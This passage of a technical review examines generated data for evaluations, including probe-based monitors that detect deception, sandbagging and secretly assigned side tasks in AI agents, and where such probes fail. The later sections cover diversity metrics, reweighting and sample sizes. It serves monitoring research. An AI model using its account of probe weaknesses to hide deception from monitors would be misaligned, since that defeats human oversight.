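Cleaner labels in the generated conversations can explain only a little of the gap if the labelling errors in the real ones are random. A generator writes each conversation to fit a label, whereas existing conversations are labelled afterwards, and some of those labels will be wrong. If a fraction e of the labels in a balanced set is wrong at random, even a perfect probe cannot have an AUC above 1 − e. Probes trained and tested on the same real set averaged about 0.98, so at most about 2% of the labels can be wrong at random. That many errors would lower an AUC of 0.98 to 0.96, not to 0.80.

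Systematic differences in labelling are harder to rule out. When a language model checked contested examples, it rejected about a fifth of the labels in a set of tool-using conversations. In one of the harmful-reply sets it rejected about a sixth, mostly because the label reflected the user's request rather than the reply. A probe trained on such a set can learn its labelling standard and score well there, while a probe trained elsewhere scores lower because it applies a different standard. Some of the poor transfer between real sets may therefore come from disagreement about what counts as harmful or high-stakes.

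Another likely cause is that a single model wrote every kind of conversation in each generated set. It may use the same few phrases to signal high stakes in a medical record and in a chat, so a probe that detects those phrases will seem to transfer between them. The real sets came from different sources, with different formats and writing habits. Testing each probe on another generator's conversations would show how much of the transfer depends on one model's style.

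### Responses written by another model

Generated training data also usually contains off-policy responses, which come from a source other than the monitored model, whereas the probe will eventually be applied to responses the model produced itself, called on-policy. The model can still process off-policy responses and supply activations, but these may differ when the words are not its own.

Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* that the effect of the method used to generate training data varies greatly between behaviours, and is largest for those defined by the intent of a response rather than its surface form. They also suggest that closing the gap between domains may take much more diverse training data.

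The strongest evidence that off-policy data can be enough comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicted something it had reason to believe. Most of the transcripts are existing examples with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false answer. For most of the monitored models, none of the text was on-policy. When the researchers included on-policy text from a model, they added off-policy examples to the same family so that a probe could not rely on where the text came from.

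The researchers then tested the probes on the monitored models' own work as software agents, in 14 scenarios where some agents were secretly told to carry out a second task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probe had an AUC of 0.987 for recognising steps after the secret task began, while the best monitor that read only the agents' visible actions had 0.977. Performance kept improving as the researchers added training data, up to the full set.

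An artificial and mostly off-policy training set can therefore produce a good monitor if it is broad enough. The test was also artificial because the agents were told to misbehave, so the scores are weaker evidence about models that deceive for their own reasons. Probes on the smallest models did much worse.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

A probe trained on a narrow dataset can generalise less well. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on the sandbagging dataset, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on examples from each target dataset reached about 0.94 to 0.95 on insider trading and 0.87 on sandbagging.

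The original probe failed even though the information it needed was available. Using labels from the target data, Yoo and Skapars selected an average of 8 to 15 directions in the activations and retrained the probe on the role-play examples using only those directions. It then reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.832 on sandbagging. The full probe had apparently relied on features specific to the role-play scenarios. When a language model instead chose the directions by reading role-play examples, without any target data, the probe still improved on the original, scoring 0.881 and 0.662. These results come from one small model and one training set, so they cannot show how much of the difference from Hollinsworth and colleagues' results is due to breadth.

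A test set's design can raise a probe's score even when the monitored model wrote every response. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers from models acting as ordinary assistants and false ones from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. Most of the earlier probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But the system prompt, which sets the model's role, revealed the label, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character. When the researchers placed both the true and false answers after the character's prompt, one probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44, both worse than chance, while a third probe's barely changed.

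The second test is harder than ordinary use, because a model playing a flat-earther would rarely give the true answer. So it is better evidence of what the probes rely on than of how often they would fail. Many probes seemed to rate an answer as more likely to be true if it obeyed the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including examples where the prompt called for a wrong answer, so the true answer disobeyed it. That probe scored 0.98 in both tests.

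## Widening a generated test set and correcting its score

A researcher with a narrow generated test set can prompt the generator for a wider range of inputs before running the test, or adjust the score afterwards. Most of the evidence on widening is about how varied the output looks, and very little is about whether the test score becomes more accurate. The score corrections use simple mathematics, but they all need some real data.

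### Measuring variety with the Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology, where researchers convert the mixture of species in a population into an effective number of species. The Vendi score estimates how many completely different items a set is equivalent to:

1. Choose a function that gives the similarity of two items, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical.
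2. Put the similarities between all n items into an n × n table, K.
3. Compute the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated as shares.
4. Take the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

These are the results for two sets of three pictures:

| Set | Similarity of each pair | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0.95 | 0.967, 0.017, 0.017 | 1.18 |
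| Completely different | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3.00 |

The score can detect a lack of variety that counting labels would miss. Friedman and Dieng found that samples from some GANs covered every labelled class in a dataset but were still less varied than the dataset.

However, the score uses only the generated items, so it cannot show which real kinds are missing. If the similarity function responds to setting and style, a robin in snow, a robin in flight and an ink drawing of a robin could score close to 3, the same as a robin, a penguin and an ostrich. Detecting that the first set has no penguin requires real examples, or at least a list of the kinds that exist.

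Rare kinds also have little effect on the score. A set of 95 identical robins and 5 identical penguins scores 1.22, compared with 1 for robins alone. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces versions of the score with an adjustable order. Orders below 1 give rare kinds more influence, and with an order of 0.5, the same set scores 1.44.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of variety on simulated data and Wikipedia sentences. They separately varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them, and how different the topics were. No measure responded to only one of these changes, so you can't tell from a higher score whether a set has gained new kinds or just has a more even mixture. On the Wikipedia sentences, the average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88 for graph entropy, the best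 measure, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. The widely used average distance between pairs did worse than both. The results also depended on the network used to represent the sentences. With a network trained to recognise writing style, the measures could not capture variety of topic.

### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy for language models that needs only a different prompt. A request for one joke about coffee tends to get the most typical joke. A request for five jokes with their probabilities tends to get a typical spread of jokes, which should be closer to the variety the model learned in pretraining. To use the method, a researcher can:

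1. Ask for several answers, often five, and a probability for each.
2. Keep all the answers, or draw one at random according to the stated probabilities.
3. Repeat until there are enough.

The prompt can also ask only for answers below a certain probability, to get more unusual ones.

In creative writing, the method raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. More capable models tended to benefit more. The experiments covered stories, simulated dialogues, open-ended questions and training data, but not test sets.

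Much of the gain may come from asking for a list. In April 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared prompts that asked for all possible answers, with and without probabilities. Their coverage measure adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides the sum by the highest possible total. These are the results for 200 answers per question on a set of open-ended questions:

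| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| List all answers with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| Verbalized-sampling format without probabilities | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| Verbalized-sampling format with probabilities | 25.5% | 17.5% |

Adding probabilities to the plain prompt lowered coverage, but adding them to the other format raised it by a point or less. The plain list did best for both models. A researcher who only wants more variety could therefore leave the probabilities out.

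Asking a model for a long list of answers can increase variety but lower quality. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, 50 answers from a randomly chosen model included about 14 distinct ones when the prompt asked for one answer at a time, and about 28 when it asked for all 50 in a list. But the average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and later answers in a list tended to be worse. In a test set, some of those weaker answers could be invalid inputs.

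The stated probabilities may still be useful for estimating shares. *CogGym* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how people's answers to psychological experiments would be distributed, and also ran the model ten times on each question. In text experiments, the median divergence from people's answers was 0.11 for the stated distribution and 0.29 for the repeated runs. Ten runs give only a rough distribution, which may explain part of the difference.

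Two studies have used verbalized sampling to build tests. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reworded requests to test email agents, but rewrites generated one at a time kept starting with the same stock phrase. It instead asked for six candidates at a time, each with a different framing from a menu. From the candidates that passed automatic checks, it chose the one whose opening words had been used least and sent it to judges. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used a multi-round version to write test instructions for agents that operate computers. This produced more varied instructions than a single request, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the probabilities from that of the extra rounds. Neither result shows that the wider test gave a more accurate failure rate.

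### Listing attributes first

A researcher can list the attributes that matter and request every combination, rather than leaving the variety to the model. For a test on customer complaints, five products, four tones, three lengths and two levels of justification give 120 combinations, and five texts for each make a test set of 600. Each text then has a record of its requested attributes, which the researcher can use to correct the score later.

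Researchers have used this method to build tests, including the searches for rare combinations that image classifiers get wrong. It reliably produces cases that a plain prompt almost never would, but only if somebody has thought of them. A list written by a language model may contain mostly typical items, just as requests for an unusual fruit mostly returned durian and rambutan. Naming an attribute also doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour. Song and Hong specified the age and education of their invented respondents and still got almost no low answers.

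Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *T-DIG*, trained a language model to turn one image prompt into several that differ in a chosen attribute, such as dog breed or camera angle. Across four image generators, this raised variety in that attribute to 2.3 times that of repeated sampling, while the pictures' match to the original prompt fell by less than 2%. The best general method for increasing variety reached 1.8 times, with a 6% fall in match. Its pictures varied about as much overall, but less in the chosen attribute. Khanuja and colleagues designed the system to give users a wider choice of pictures and did not use it to test classifiers. Their comparison is still relevant to test sets, because more varied backgrounds would do little to improve a test that lacks unusual breeds.

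A model can also learn to choose the attributes itself. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) confirmed that asking instruction-tuned models for several stories at once increases variety, but not to the level of the base models. They then pretrained models on documents with short notes on features such as topic and type of text. Fine-tuning taught the models to write from such notes without changing which notes they tended to choose. When given a prompt, a model first writes its own notes and then a response that fits them. For stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base version. The researchers measured only the variety and quality of the output. The method also requires control over pretraining, which few people who build tests have.

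### Optimising an image generator's starting noise

Because a text-to-image model often draws similar pictures from different starting noise, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, adjust the noise until the pictures differ more:

1. Generate four pictures from random noise.
2. Score how different they are from one another and how good each one looks.
3. Calculate how small changes to the noise would raise the score, and make those changes.
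4. Repeat until the pictures are varied enough or the computing budget runs out.

The prompt and the generator stay the same, and a penalty stops the noise from becoming too unlike ordinary random noise. The table compares the method with random noise and with an earlier method that picks four varied pictures from 64 candidates. The figures are average Vendi scores, which cannot exceed 4 for a set of four:

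| Generator | Random noise | Four chosen from 64 | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 2.00 | 2.77 | 4.00 |
| Flux.1 schnell | 2.01 | 2.47 | 2.75 |

SDXL-Turbo's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the optimisation used a closely related measure of variety. But a separate measure based on human judgments of similarity also rose, from 0.26 to 0.46. Picture quality improved slightly for SDXL-Turbo and fell slightly for Flux. Starting from noise with stronger large-scale patterns also raised the optimised Flux score to 3.04.

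Harrington and colleagues tested the method only as a way to diversify output. The variety it adds is mostly in colour, orientation and style, so it may still produce no penguins. The pictures are also no longer random samples from the generator. If one in four is an ink drawing, that proportion is a result of the optimisation and is not evidence of how common ink drawings are.

### Reweighting by real shares

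Widening a test set changes its mixture of cases but rarely makes the mixture match real use. If the real shares are known, the researcher can correct for this after the test. In the earlier worked example, a system passed 95% of typical cases and 60% of unusual ones. The probe set was 95% typical, compared with 60% in real use, so it gave a score of about 93%. To correct the score, the researcher multiplies each pass rate by the real share:

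0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 60% = 81%

This is the true score. Weighting each typical case by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and each unusual case by 0.40/0.05, or 8, gives the same result.

The large weights make the result less precise. In a set of 200 independent cases, only 10 would be unusual, and those 10 would determine 40% of the score. The standard error would rise from about 1.8 points to 6.3. If the researcher instead generated 100 cases of each kind and then reweighted, the standard error would be about 2.4 points. Listing attributes first and reweighting afterwards therefore work well together.

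The correction also requires accurate shares. If the researcher believes that 30% of real cases are unusual but the true figure is 40%, the corrected score is 84.5%, which is 3.5 points too high.

Reweighting cannot make up for a kind of input that the generator never produces. If such inputs make up 10% of real use and the system passes 85% of everything else, the true score could be anywhere from 76.5% to 86.5%. A large enough sample of real cases can reveal the missing kind. The chance of finding at least one example in n real cases is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the kind's share of real use. For a 95% chance, a researcher needs 59 real cases if the share is 5% and 299 if it is 1%.

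Reweighting also cannot restore variation within a kind. If the generated penguins all face the camera, the system may pass 75% of the generated unusual cases but only 60% of the real ones. The reweighted score is then 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 75% = 87%, which is still 6 points too high even though each kind has the correct share.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap machine judgments with a few reliable human ones. In its usual form, all the inputs are real. A machine grades N inputs, people and the machine both grade another n inputs from the same source, and the estimate is

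machine's average on the N inputs + average of (human grade − machine grade) on the n inputs

Suppose a machine grader passes 88% of 10,000 real responses. On another 200, it passes 89%, but human graders pass 83%. The machine's pass rate is about 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 82%. This works because both groups come from the same population, so the machine's average error should be the same in each.

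Replacing the 10,000 real responses with generated ones breaks that assumption. The correction still removes the grader's error on real inputs, but it doesn't remove the difference between generated and real inputs. On average, what remains is

error = machine's average on generated inputs − machine's average on real inputs

In the worked example, a perfect grader would report 93% on the generated set and agree with people on every real case. The correction would be zero, so the estimate would stay at 93%, although the true score is 81%.

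Subtracting the difference between the generated score and a small real sample's score doesn't help either. If the generated score is 93% and the real sample's score is 80%, subtracting the 13-point difference gives the real sample's 80% again, so the generated data contributes nothing.

The method could work with matched copies. A researcher would generate a copy of each real input, for example from its caption, and measure how the system's results differ between the originals and the copies. The larger generated set would have to be copies of other real inputs from the same population. This could save labelling, but the researcher would still have to collect those inputs. The copies would improve the estimate only if the system tended to get the same result, pass or fail, on an input and its copy.

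### When generated data improves an estimate

The strongest evidence for generated test data comes from van Breugel and colleagues (2023), whose generated records roughly halved the error for small groups defined by two features. They also used generated records to predict accuracy in a population with a different mix of people. The usual method, reweighting or resampling the real test records, fails when a few records must represent a large group. Across five datasets, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.0 to 5.6 points with generated records and 15.9 to 25.1 points with resampled real ones.

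In one experiment, researchers trained seven classifiers on American prostate cancer records and estimated their accuracy on British patients. They knew only how a few features, such as age and cancer stage, were distributed among the British patients. They drew values of these features from the British data and used a generator to fill in the rest of each record. The resulting accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 18.0 for resampled American records and 25.8 for the original American test set. Ranking the classifiers by their scores on the generated records also gave the correct order. When the researchers matched only age, the estimates were poor because the two populations differed in other ways.

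This is reweighting with a generator that fills in sparse regions of the data. It works only if the generator has learned how the features are related. Van Breugel and colleagues compared three generators on groups defined by race in a table of personal records. The best one had errors of 0.3 to 3.0 points for four of the five groups, but 17.6 points for the second largest. The other two generators had errors of 16 to 27 and 24 to 38 points. A standard measure of distance between generated and held-out real records ranked the three correctly, so a researcher can reject a poor generator before using it.

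The benefit also depends on how much real data there is. Generated records added nothing for groups that already had plenty of real ones. When a group had fewer than ten real records, the uncertainty intervals could be 10 to 20 points wide, and the researchers recommend collecting more data instead. Their evidence comes from tabular data, so it may not apply to images or conversations generated by a general-purpose model.

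### How many real examples reveal a gap

Comparing a generated score with a small real sample can show whether the generated score is wrong. Let g be the generated score and p the system's true score in real use. The number of independent real examples needed is roughly

n = (1.96 √(g(1 − g)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p)))² / (g − p)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For the worked example, with g = 0.93 and p = 0.81, this is

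n = (1.96 × 0.255 + 0.84 × 0.392)² / 0.12² ≈ 48

Smaller gaps need many more examples:

| True score | Gap from a generated score of 93% | Real examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 20 points | about 20 |
| 81% | 12 points | about 50 |
| 88% | 5 points | about 240 |
| 91% | 2 points | about 1,400 |

The formula is only approximate for the smaller samples. The examples must also be a random sample of real use, because cases chosen for convenience may be as typical as the generated ones.

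Fifty real examples can show that 93% is too high, but they give only a rough estimate of the true score, with a standard error of nearly 6 points. The researcher can also sort them into typical and unusual cases, then use the share of each kind to reweight the scores on a generated set with 100 cases of each. This lowers the standard error to about 3.4 points. The estimate improves only if the generated cases of each kind are as hard as the real ones, and fifty real examples are enough to reveal only a large difference in difficulty.
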